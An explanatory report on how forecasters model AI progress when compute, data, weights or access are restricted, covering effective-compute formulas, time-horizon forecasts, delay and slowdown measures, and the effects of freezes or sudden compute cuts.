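# Modelling AI futures in which chips, data or models are withheld

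## What does it mean to model an AI future with an input withheld?

Modelling an AI future with an input withheld means forecasting how AI development would change if some or all developers lost something they need, such as AI chips, rented computing power, training data, the published parameters of a trained model, or online access to the strongest models. These forecasts matter to policy because governments already restrict some of these inputs (the United States limits the AI chips that companies may sell to China), and proposals for stricter measures, up to a worldwide pause, depend on claims about how much time a restriction would gain.

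A modeller first projects a baseline for how AI capabilities would develop with the input available. The modeller then removes or reduces the input, leaves the rest of the model unchanged and runs the projection again. The difference between the two projections is the estimated effect of withholding the input.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is one example. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The input is compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems. In the baseline scenario, OpenAI's research and training compute keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate, and a model that completes month-long software tasks half the time arrives in 2029. In the second scenario, compute follows OpenAI's own projections,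 in which growth slows from about 2028, and such a model arrives in 2033.

The slower path in that example is what the company expected to spend, with nothing withheld. If compute growth is going to slow anyway, a rule that holds developers to the slower path doesn't delay them, but a modeller who measures the rule against the old trend will credit it with four years of delay. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives two reasons to expect such slowing: investors prefer to scale up in steps and check the returns at each one, and larger projects take longer to plan and build. The baseline is therefore itself a forecast, and it can be wrong.

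Leaving the rest of the model unchanged is also a simplification. A developer that cannot buy chips may hire more researchers, and a developer under a cap may stop investing in data centres it cannot fully use. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models a leading and a following country, treats the growth of compute as given. It lists this as a limitation because restraint could change the incentive to invest.

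### Inputs, and what developers do with compute

Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* divides the inputs to modern AI into compute, data and algorithmic progress, and argues that compute matters most. Modellers measure compute in operations (FLOP) or in chips, often as H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. A country can own chips or rent them in another country's data centre (remote access), so restricting sales and restricting rentals are two ways to withhold compute.

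Other restrictions apply to things that a leading developer has already made. The developer may publish a model's weights, the parameters that let anyone run and modify it, or keep them and sell access to the model on its own servers. Customers can train a weaker model on the outputs, which is called distillation. Research methods also spread, through papers, staff who change jobs, and theft. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists security for "algorithmic secrets" beside security for weights as something governments could promote. The spread of weights, outputs and methods from the leader to the developers behind it is called diffusion. Stopping it hardly slows the leader, which already has all of these, so modelling withheld weights or methods is nearly always about the gap between developers.

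A developer divides its compute among training final models, running experiments to test research ideas, running AI systems that do part of the research, studying safety, and serving customers. In Gan's baseline, a leading developer spends half its compute on capability research and 5 per cent on safety research, which leaves 45 per cent for customers. felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, puts the final training run at about 10 per cent of all research and development compute. If that is right, a cap on the size of single training runs would leave most research compute free for experiments.

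How a developer divides its compute among uses also matters after a cut. A developer with Gan's shares that lost half of its compute could keep capability research at its old level if it stopped serving customers and dropped its safety work, though it would lose its revenue. A model that shrinks every use in proportion would predict a slowdown that this developer could avoid, at least until its money ran out.

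### From inputs to capability

Most of these models connect inputs to capability through effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for the software efficiency with which the developer spent it:

$$C_{\text{eff}} = A \times C$$

Here $C$ is training compute in operations and $A$ is software efficiency, the capability that a given quantity of training compute yields, relative to a reference year. A run of $10^{26}$ operations with methods four times as efficient as those of 2025 counts as $4 \times 10^{26}$ operations of 2025 quality. A second rule translates effective compute into capability. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, earlier models estimated how much effective compute it would take to match the human brain. The group's own model instead extrapolates measured time horizons to the horizon at which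 the group guesses an AI system could take over all of a developer's coding work, a milestone it calls the Automated Coder.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so a modeller can hold one factor constant and let the other grow. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that software efficiency rises about 3.5-fold a year. If training compute grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows about 14-fold. Freezing training compute without slowing algorithmic progress would reduce this to about 3.5-fold, a little under half the former pace on a logarithmic scale.

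These models differ mainly in whether a freeze would slow algorithmic progress. Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, and experiments use compute. Whitfill and colleagues make experiment compute the only input to algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in compute growth slows algorithmic progress by the same proportion. Their assumption excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. The AI Futures Project also includes human and AI labour as inputs, though experiment compute becomes a bottleneck once coding takes little effort. Because of this choice, modellers who agree on every figure for chips can still estimate very different delays.

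The formula has no separate term for data. The AI Futures Project implicitly assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, so its model is a poor tool for studying a data shortage. The formula also leaves out weights and access to hosted models. To include them, a modeller has to add a channel through which one developer gains from another's work. Gan does this by giving the follower two sources of progress, its own research and a diffusion term that closes about a tenth of the remaining gap to the leader each month.

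### Four choices in every restriction

Modelling a future in which an input is withheld requires assumptions about who faces the restriction, how severe it is, when it starts and how much of the input still gets through. Studies that seem to contradict each other often differ in only one of these assumptions.

A restriction on everyone stops growth at the frontier and leaves no unrestricted leader for others to copy. When only one country is restricted, for example by chip export controls, developers elsewhere continue their work, and their methods and published weights still reach the restricted country. If a country restrains only itself, its rivals can keep learning from what it has already built.

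Restrictions range in severity from slower growth to a freeze, a cut and total denial, though this order is less obvious than it sounds. The table's no-restriction row uses Gan's assumption that compute doubles every six months, and the other rows are simple arithmetic.

| Restriction | Compute after 24 months (start = 1) | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None, doubling every 6 months | 16 | 100% |
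| Slower growth, doubling every 12 months | 4 | 25% |
| Tenfold cut, then growth at the old rate | 1.6 | 10% |
| Freeze at the starting level | 1 | 6% |
| Tenfold cut, then a freeze | 0.1 | 0.6% |

A tenfold cut in compute initially leaves a developer with much less than a freeze would, but if growth resumes after the cut, the freeze leaves the developer with less from about month 20 onwards. A model of total denial also has to specify whether existing chips are affected. Denying a country all new chips amounts to a freeze, since the installed chips keep running until they wear out, whereas shutting its data centres takes compute to zero.

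The timing of a restriction matters because capability advances unevenly and because unused capacity for progress, called an overhang, builds up while the restriction is in force. felipecalerof considers a six-month pause on large training runs that ends well before AI becomes dangerous. Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so developers advance faster than usual once it ends. The dangerous period begins somewhat later than it would have, but it lasts no longer, and it is shorter if the faster progress coincides with it. On this argument, a restriction has to be in force when extra time is useful.

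The reach of a rule is the share of the targeted supply that it stops after leakage through exemptions, licences and smuggling. If a country imports all its chips, a ban with a reach of 50 per cent leaves it half its supply, one of 80 per cent leaves a fifth and one of 95 per cent leaves a twentieth, so the last few points of reach matter far more than the first. Many published figures assume perfect reach. For example, the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) calculated that developers confined to older, export-compliant chips could pay roughly ten times as much for training by 2027, provided that the controls kept the same technological threshold and were "maximally effective". Others can easily omit these conditions when they repeat the figure.

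### Measures of the result

The most common result is a delay, measured as how much later a named milestone arrives than it would have without the restriction. The milestone has to be named because later milestones are usually delayed more. In Whitfill and colleagues' work, the ability to complete month-long tasks arrives four years late at 50 per cent reliability and seven years late at 80 per cent, because the more demanding milestone lies further into the period of slow growth.

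The slowdown factor is the time between two milestones under a restriction, divided by the time without it. It depends on the starting date. In the same forecast, AI becomes able to do month-long tasks eight years after 2025 instead of four, a factor of two. Measured from 2028, when the compute paths diverge, it takes about five years instead of one, a factor of about five.

Delay and slowdown factor can rank policies differently. Gan models a takeoff, the period from the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which lasts 18 months at full speed. Slowing all of it threefold extends it to 54 months, a delay of 36. Slowing only the last 3 months threefold extends them to 9, a delay of 6. Judged by delay alone, the first policy looks six times as good. But progress accelerates in this model, so half of the rise in capability happens in those last 3 months, and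 Gan places three quarters of the danger there. Slowing only the first 15 months threefold would produce a delay of 30 months but leave the last 3 as fast as before.

When restrictions apply to one country, the main question is usually how far it is behind the leader, and Gan separates several things that people call a lead. The capability gap is the difference in capability on a given day. The calendar lag is the time since the leader had the follower's current capability. The catch-up time is how long the leader could halt and still be ahead. These last two can differ for the same pair of countries. In the baseline, the follower's calendar lag is 6 months but its catch-up time is 12 months, because diffusion weakens as the gap closes and the follower has to cover the last part mostly through its own research.

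Finally, modellers calculate the probability of catastrophe from a hazard rate, the chance per month that a disaster such as a loss of control over AI happens, given that it has not happened yet. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard $H$, and the probability is $P = 1 - e^{-H}$. One per cent a month for a year gives $H = 0.12$ and a probability of about 11 per cent. The same rate gives 16 per cent over an 18-month takeoff and 42 per cent over the 54 months of the slowed version. Delay by itself can thus raise the total risk. For a threefold slowdown to lower it, the average monthly hazard has to fall to less than a third of its original level, either because slower steps are safer or because safety researchers use the extra time. A model of delay does not show whether the hazard would fall that far, so modellers have to add a separate assumption about it.

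### Forecasts, conditional models and scenarios

A forecast states what its author expects to happen, while a conditional model states what would follow if certain assumptions held, whether or not its author expects them to. The two can differ even when they come from the same person. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers behind *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, ran the model with his own parameters and got a median of late 2030. His forecast has a median of mid-2032, mainly because he allowed for unknown errors in the model and for data shortages that it leaves out. Most work on withheld inputs is conditional, so quoting its results as forecasts leaves out the assumptions they depend on.

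A written scenario is a detailed story about one possible course of events, and people use it to test plans. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios, and AI progress slows in two of them. It does not estimate how likely each one is, and it leaves out any action by the UK government so that officials can test their own policies against each story. A scenario can also be a proposal. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which describes itself as a recommendation, has the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 under a "Plan A". Scenarios are good for exposing practical gaps in a plan, such as not specifying who inspects which data centre. They are weak evidence of how long a delay would last, because the writer chose its length.

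When one kind of work borrows numbers from another, it is easy to lose track of whether they are judgements or estimates. Gan's 18-month takeoff and 75 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed are both judgements, taken from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan fits the model's parameters to them, says that they describe a scenario and are not estimates, and also reports results for a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe.

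## If compute grows more slowly for everyone, how much later do capabilities arrive?

A gradual slowdown that affects every developer is the easiest restriction to model, because the modeller needs only a rule relating compute growth to capability growth. Whitfill and colleagues derive such a rule for time horizon. They find that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of research and development (R&D) compute, the sum of training and experiment compute, so halving compute growth would also halve horizon growth.

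Their horizon data come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to complete most of the software tasks in its test suite and records how long they take, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then fits a curve that relates this time to a model's chance of success. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success. The 80 per cent horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

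### How the proportionality follows

The derivation starts from two equations. The first makes time horizon $Y$ a function of effective compute, $AC$:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

The second is a standard economic model of how research produces ideas, with experiment compute $E$ as its only input:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

The percentage growth rate of software efficiency, $A$, is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$, where $E$ is experiment compute. The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much extra progress comes from extra experiments, and $\beta$ sets how quickly ideas become harder to find as methods improve. The growth rate can stay steady only if $A^{\beta}$ grows as fast as $E^{\lambda}$, so software efficiency ends up growing $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast as experiment compute.

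If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of R&D compute, both grow at its rate $g$. The growth rate of time horizon is then

$$g_Y = \varepsilon \left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of time horizon with respect to effective compute. For $g_Y$ to be proportional to $g$, this elasticity has to stay constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it did from two trends. Between 2019 and 2025 time horizon doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew at a steady rate, which could not both have happened if $\varepsilon$ had been changing. A constant elasticity makes $F$ a power law, $Y \propto (AC)^{\varepsilon}$.

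They estimate $\varepsilon$ at about 0.45 and take a value of about 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$ from earlier work on OpenAI. With these values, doubling training compute while methods stay the same multiplies the time horizon by about 1.4. Doubling experiment compute as well improves the methods, which eventually raises the total multiplier to about 1.85.

When compute growth falls, algorithmic progress continues near its old pace for a while before slowing. Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of this adjustment at some months. Their formula leaves out this lag, so it slightly overstates the delay in capabilities. The error is small when compute growth tapers off, but it makes the formula a poor guide to sudden cuts.

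### A test on two model families

If $F$ is a power law, models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, because each family contains models of several sizes trained in nearly the same way. They inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

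This gave 30 data points over about four orders of magnitude of training compute. After allowing each family its own starting level on each benchmark, a single slope shared by both families on every benchmark explained 90.6 per cent of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). But the line flattened at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, so the ratio of text to model size, which affects how efficiently training uses compute, varied between models. When Whitfill and colleagues counted only the compute that an efficiently trained model would have needed for the same result, the R² rose to 0.949.

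A curve that bends downwards fits even better, with an R² of 0.972. The slowdown implied by OpenAI's spending plans delays a one-week time horizon by two years on the straight line and by seven on the bent curve, where each further step in capability takes more compute than the last. If returns to compute rise instead, the straight line overstates the delay. METR (2026) raises this possibility in a note on the limits of time horizon, reasoning that an AI system that could do anything a human can would have an infinite horizon, so growth should eventually become faster than exponential. Data from two model families are not enough to determine which way the curve bends beyond the observed range.

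The test also does not check the second equation. It compares models that share the same methods, so it cannot show whether methods improve because of experiment compute. The same data give an estimate of algorithmic progress of 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

### The forecast, and why later milestones slip further

The forecast multiplies future compute growth by the ratio of past horizon growth to past compute growth, so it doesn't need separate values for $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda/\beta$. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the ratio only for OpenAI, the developer with the most data on both horizons and compute, using its tax filings and figures collected by Epoch AI. For future compute growth, they used OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed that growth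 stays at its 2029–2030 rate afterwards. They also assumed that the number of operations a dollar buys keeps rising as it did from 2018 to 2025.

On this path, compute growth slows from about 2028, which produces the four-year delay to a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability (2033 instead of 2029) and the seven-year delay at 80. The difference follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a milestone would have come $T$ years after the slowdown began, and growth falls to a fraction $f$ of its old rate. The remaining progress then takes $T/f$ years, so the delay is

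$$\text{delay} = T\left(\frac{1}{f} - 1\right)$$

Milestones reached before the slowdown are not delayed, and later ones are delayed more the further they lie beyond it on the old trend. In OpenAI's case, the delay rises from two years for a one-week horizon to four years for a one-month horizon, and these milestones are about 14 months apart on the old trend. This puts $f$ at roughly a third, so each further year of progress on the old trend adds about two years of delay. Requiring 80 per cent reliability lengthens the delay just as requiring longer tasks does, because a model's 80 per cent horizon is always shorter than its 50 per cent horizon.

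A milder slowdown shows the same pattern. METR treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the task suite it used until mid-2026, so 16 hours is a reasonable starting point for the 50 per cent horizon. METR defines a month of full-time work as 167 hours, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). Going from 16 hours to 167 takes $\log_2(167/16) \approx 3.4$ doublings, or 13.5 months at one doubling every four months. If compute growth halves, for example from doubling every 6 months to doubling every 12, each doubling of the horizon takes eight months and the total is 27 months, a delay of 13.5 months. The starting point for the 80 per cent horizon is lower. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives 4 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

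| Milestone | Doublings needed | At the old pace | With compute growth halved | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month at 50%, from 16 hours | 3.4 | 13.5 months | 27 months | 13.5 months |
| Work-month at 80%, from 4 hours | 5.4 | 21.5 months | 43 months | 21.5 months |
| Work-year at 50%, from 16 hours | 7.0 | 28 months | 56 months | 28 months |

All three rows have a slowdown factor of two, yet the delay ranges from just over one year to more than two. The table assumes that the slowdown starts immediately. If it started a year from now, only six weeks of progress towards the first milestone would remain, so the delay would also be six weeks.

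### Researchers, human and artificial

Leaving researchers out of the second equation makes little difference as long as they are human. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues model algorithmic progress as depending on both labour and experiment compute, with about two thirds of the weight on labour. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If that continues while compute growth halves, horizon growth falls by about 45 per cent instead of 50, because hiring is too slow relative to compute growth to make up for much of the slowdown.

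AI research labour could grow much faster than a human staff. If total research labour, human and AI, grew as fast as compute does now and kept that pace through the slowdown, the appendix formula would give a fall of only about a third. But AI researchers run on chips, so slower compute growth would probably hold them back too. If labour growth halved along with compute growth, the fall would again be the full 50 per cent. The result therefore depends on how much more research AI systems can do per chip as they improve. The extreme case is the software-only singularity, which Whitfill and colleagues exclude by assumption.

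The most direct evidence on AI's contribution comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's scores on a general capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that this was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute", and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

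If that attribution is right, the proportionality rule has already failed at one leading developer, since progress sped up without a matching rise in compute growth. But the rule concerns all R&D compute, and METR's statement covers only training compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times R&D compute to the power 0.45. In that model, doubling the pace of progress would take about a 3.5-fold rise in labour alone, or a doubling of both inputs. After allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Naam cites a similar finding by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that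 faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the change.

Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The size of the acceleration is also uncertain: it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR also warned that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Still, Tadepalli's correction reduces AI's contribution without removing it, so leaving labour out is a less safe simplification now than it was in 2025. The gap between Anthropic and other developers is also a reason for caution about forecasts that take their ratio from a single company, as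 Whitfill and colleagues' does.

### The pace measured in 2026

The forecast's logic has held up better than its baseline, which now looks too slow. If horizons had doubled every seven months, the 59 minutes that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 would have grown to a little over 3 hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was 12 hours. That estimate is very noisy, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*), but the whole interval lies above the old trend. Measured from GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, the 12-hour estimate implies a doubling time of 4.7 months. The low end of the interval implies 5.6 months and the high end 3.5.

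Part of the earlier growth in time horizons may have been easier than it looked. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This counts against the constant elasticity in Whitfill and colleagues' model, because the gains by AI systems released between early 2023 and late 2024 were mainly within this easier range. It doesn't account for the recent fast growth, because the rise from 40 minutes in December 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026 was above that range.

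Growth in compute does not seem to fully explain a four-month doubling time for horizons either. OpenAI's R&D compute grew at nearly the same rate as its time horizon from 2018 to 2025, so under the proportionality rule, compute would also have to double roughly every four months, or grow eightfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute rose about 2.2-fold between mid-2024 and mid-2025. To make up the difference, chips would have had to deliver more than three times as many operations per dollar within a year, far more than hardware normally improves. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, probably contributed. It has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and METR's tasks are mostly of that kind.

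On a faster baseline, with time horizons doubling every four months, a 16-hour horizon in spring 2026 would grow to one month around the middle of 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The four-year delay to that milestone would then disappear. The slowdown could still delay longer tasks and higher reliability, but the original dates for those no longer hold either.

It is less certain that a model with a one-month horizon on METR's tasks could do a month's work. When METR (2026) introduced a larger task suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. In a note on the measure's limits, METR adds that people usually do month-long tasks together, while the suite's tasks are self-contained. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,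 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), exponential growth continued for some capabilities, but the models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

Data from inside AI companies point to a larger gap between benchmarks and real work. Naam calculates that AI systems reach 80 per cent success on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from a general capability index are 33 and 41 times as long. The 33-fold gap at OpenAI is about five doublings, so even if real horizons grew as fast as benchmark horizons, AI systems would reach a milestone in real work 20 months after reaching it on the benchmark at the old pace,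 or 40 months after if compute growth halved. Naam finds that real horizons at OpenAI have grown more slowly than the extrapolations. A slowdown that comes too late to delay a benchmark result could therefore still delay the real-world ability that policymakers care about.

### Why growth may slow without a policy

Epoch AI expects compute growth to slow because of lead times, the time between planning an AI project and deploying the model. Developers once rented all the chips they needed within days. As they spend more, they have to wait for new buildings, power plants and eventually chip factories.

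| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

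Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. These longer lead times add up because investors scale up in steps. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and at 2.2-fold growth a year it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Accounting for longer lead times, Epoch AI expects such a cluster around 2035.

If spending reached a trillion dollars in ten years instead of five, its growth rate would roughly halve, from 2.2-fold to about 1.5-fold a year. Under the proportionality rule, horizon growth would fall by somewhat less than half, because cheaper computation would keep adding to total compute. This slowdown is milder than the one in OpenAI's own projections, where growth falls to roughly a third of its old rate.

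If total compute grows more slowly, training compute may not slow until later. Epoch AI thinks leading developers could keep raising training compute fivefold a year for one or two more years by giving training a larger share of their compute. If total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, training's share would have to double each year, from a tenth to two fifths in two years, leaving little room for further increases. Experiments would meanwhile receive a shrinking share. Whitfill and colleagues' formula holds the shares fixed, so it would overestimate the delay during those years and miss the sharper slowdown afterwards.

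Lead times can also shrink. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. Epoch AI notes that governments could spend heavily up front, developers could apply for permits before they have funding, and automation could speed up construction. Investors might also commit without waiting for each model to reach the market if they had better measures of AI's commercial value. Epoch AI considers it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months to lead times, but still expects a slowdown. METR saw no major obstacle in compute, data or algorithms at Anthropic for the 12 months after October 2026, though it expressed little confidence in that finding because its view had changed several times during the assessment.

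## What happens if AI developers suddenly lose most of their compute?

A developer can lose most of its compute overnight if governments agree to shut down data centres or an attack destroys them. A modified version of the AI Futures Project's model estimates the effect. Unlike the proportionality rule of Whitfill and colleagues, it includes the lag in algorithmic progress. In the median case, a developer that loses 90 per cent of its research compute progresses about 6 times more slowly (80 per cent interval 3.5 to 8).

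This slowdown factor compares two developers that have just reached the same milestone. One keeps its compute but gets no more, and its staff stops growing. The other loses 90% of its compute, also gets no more after that, and takes about 6 times as long as the first to reach the next milestone. The slowdown would be larger if measured against a developer whose compute kept growing.

Research compute here means all the compute the developer uses for experiments, AI systems that do research, and final training runs. The model assumes the developer cuts all three by the same proportion.

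### Training compute as a stock and as a flow

The usual formula for effective compute, $C_{\text{eff}} = A \times C$, multiplies today's software efficiency by all the training compute a developer has ever used. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes the same multiplication in two earlier models, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE. A sudden loss of chips reduces the compute the developer can use from now on, and the formula has no term for that.

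A modeller who uses the formula anyway has two options, and both give wrong answers. Suppose a developer has spent 100 units of compute on training, with a software efficiency of 1, and plans to spend another 300 over the next year. It then loses nine tenths of its chips, so it can spend only 30. Its software efficiency doubles at the start of that year.

| How the modeller enters the loss | Calculation | Effective compute after a year (start = 100) |
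|---|---|---|
| Divide past and new training compute by ten | (10 + 30) × 2 | 80 |
| Divide only new training compute by ten | (100 + 30) × 2 | 260 |
| Count each unit at the efficiency with which the developer spent it | 100 × 1 + 30 × 2 | 160 |

The first calculation overestimates the slowdown because it treats the developer as worse off than when it started, although the developer still has its best model and can keep training it. The second underestimates the slowdown because it applies the new methods to the 100 old units, which were used in training runs that ended years ago. The developer needs compute to benefit from a new method, and it has little left. When software is improving quickly, the second calculation implies that even a tenfold cut would slow progress by about half or less.

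The third calculation treats training compute as a flow. Effective compute then grows by whatever the developer adds at its current level of efficiency:

$$\frac{dC_{\text{eff}}}{dt} = A \times c$$

Here $c$ is the training compute spent per year. Without the loss, the developer in the example would have reached 700.

The flow version is still a simplification, because it treats AI development as one continuous training run. Some advances may need a new model design, trained from scratch. A three-month run would take 30 months on a tenth of the chips if the methods stayed the same. A real tenfold cut in compute would therefore probably slow progress somewhat more than the model estimates.

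### Why progress does not slow tenfold

The rate of progress is the growth rate of effective compute, $Ac/C_{\text{eff}}$. On the day of the loss, $c$ falls tenfold while $A$ and $C_{\text{eff}}$ stay the same, so progress slows tenfold at first. It then partly recovers, because researchers keep finding better methods and each operation adds more effective compute. The rate of progress rises until effective compute is growing as fast as software efficiency.

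How far developers recover from a sudden loss of compute depends on how much the loss slows algorithmic progress. As in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the growth rate of software efficiency, $A$, equals research effort divided by $A^{\beta}$. A higher $\beta$ means that ideas become harder to find more quickly. Research effort is proportional to research compute raised to the power $\lambda$, so a tenfold cut in research compute divides research effort by $10^{\lambda}$.

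Let $N$ be the slowdown factor once the recovery is complete, and compare the two developers when they have the same effective compute. Their AI researchers are then equally capable, but the developer with fewer chips can run fewer of them. Two conditions have to hold.

1. The rate of progress is $Ac/C_{\text{eff}}$, and the developer with the cut has a tenth of the training compute. If it progresses $N$ times more slowly and not ten times, its software must be $10/N$ times as efficient as the other developer's.
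2. Its software also improves $N$ times more slowly. It has $10^{\lambda}$ times less research effort, and because its software is already better, further improvements are $(10/N)^{\beta}$ times harder to find.

The second condition gives $N = 10^{\lambda}(10/N)^{\beta}$, and solving for $N$ gives

$$N = 10^{(\lambda+\beta)/(1+\beta)}$$

If a tenfold increase in compute yields 2.5 times the research effort, $\lambda$ is about 0.4. If $\beta$ is 1.7, the exponent is then $2.1/2.7 \approx 0.78$, and $N$ is about 6. At the same level of capability, the developer whose compute was cut has 2.5 times less research effort. Its software is 1.67 times as efficient, so each further improvement is about 2.4 times harder to find. Multiplying 2.5 by 2.4 gives the sixfold slowdown.

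If ideas did not get harder to find, $\beta$ would be zero and progress would slow only by a factor of 2.5, matching the drop in research effort. If ideas got harder to find extremely fast, better software could not make up for any of the missing compute, and progress would slow by the full factor of ten.

The formula assumes that $\lambda$ is constant across the tenfold range. It also describes the period after the recovery, so it understates the slowdown just after the loss. Simulations that drop these approximations give similar answers. With median parameters, the slowdown factor is between 5.2 and about 6, depending on how capable AI is when the loss happens. If the loss happens two years before the Automated Coder, the median slowdown factor is about 5.

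### Where the parameters come from

The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of compute on research effort by polling AI researchers. The researchers' answers are informed guesses, and probably few of them have seen a leading developer lose 90% of its chips. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* states that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

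The 3.5-to-8 interval is wide mostly because of a different uncertainty, about how fast software is improving today. Under steady growth, software efficiency grows $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast as compute. If software has been improving quickly for a given growth in compute, ideas must be getting harder to find only slowly, so $\beta$ must be low and the slowdown smaller.

This creates a problem for the values in the worked example. With a $\lambda$ of 0.4 and a $\beta$ of 1.7, software efficiency grows only about a quarter as fast as compute. If experiment compute triples every year, efficiency would grow about 1.3-fold a year, far less than the 3.5-fold that Whitfill and colleagues estimate. Their ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$ is about 0.95. The table shows what different values would mean for a tenfold cut in compute.

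| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | Slowdown factor | What the values assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 2.5 | Ideas never get harder to find |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 3.8 | The polled value of $\lambda$, with a ratio of 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 6.0 | The worked example |
| 0.63 | 0.66 | 6.0 | A higher $\lambda$, with a ratio of 0.95 |
| 1 | Any | 10 | Research effort is proportional to compute |

A sixfold slowdown is easier to reconcile with the observed pace of software progress if $\lambda$ is nearer 0.6 than 0.4. The higher value is plausible after the Automated Coder, because once AI systems do most of the research, losing chips means losing researchers as well as experiments. If the loss happened today, while people still direct the research, the lower value would fit better and the slowdown could be closer to fourfold.

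Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives another reason to expect $\lambda$ to rise. It uses a formula in which extra labour is a poor substitute for missing compute. In one setting, an unlimited supply of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips could speed up software progress at most about 30-fold. At that ceiling, only compute limits progress, so $\lambda$ is 1 and a tenfold cut in compute slows progress tenfold.

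Other models of this period also depend on surveys. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that once AI could do all AI research, software would improve 2 to 32 times as fast as it did in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The estimate draws partly on surveys of AI researchers about this speed-up and about how much a shortage of compute would limit it.

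### A freeze and a fivefold cut

Under a freeze, a developer keeps the compute it has but gets no more, so its shortfall grows over time. If its research compute would otherwise have tripled every year, then after two years it has a ninth of what it would have had.

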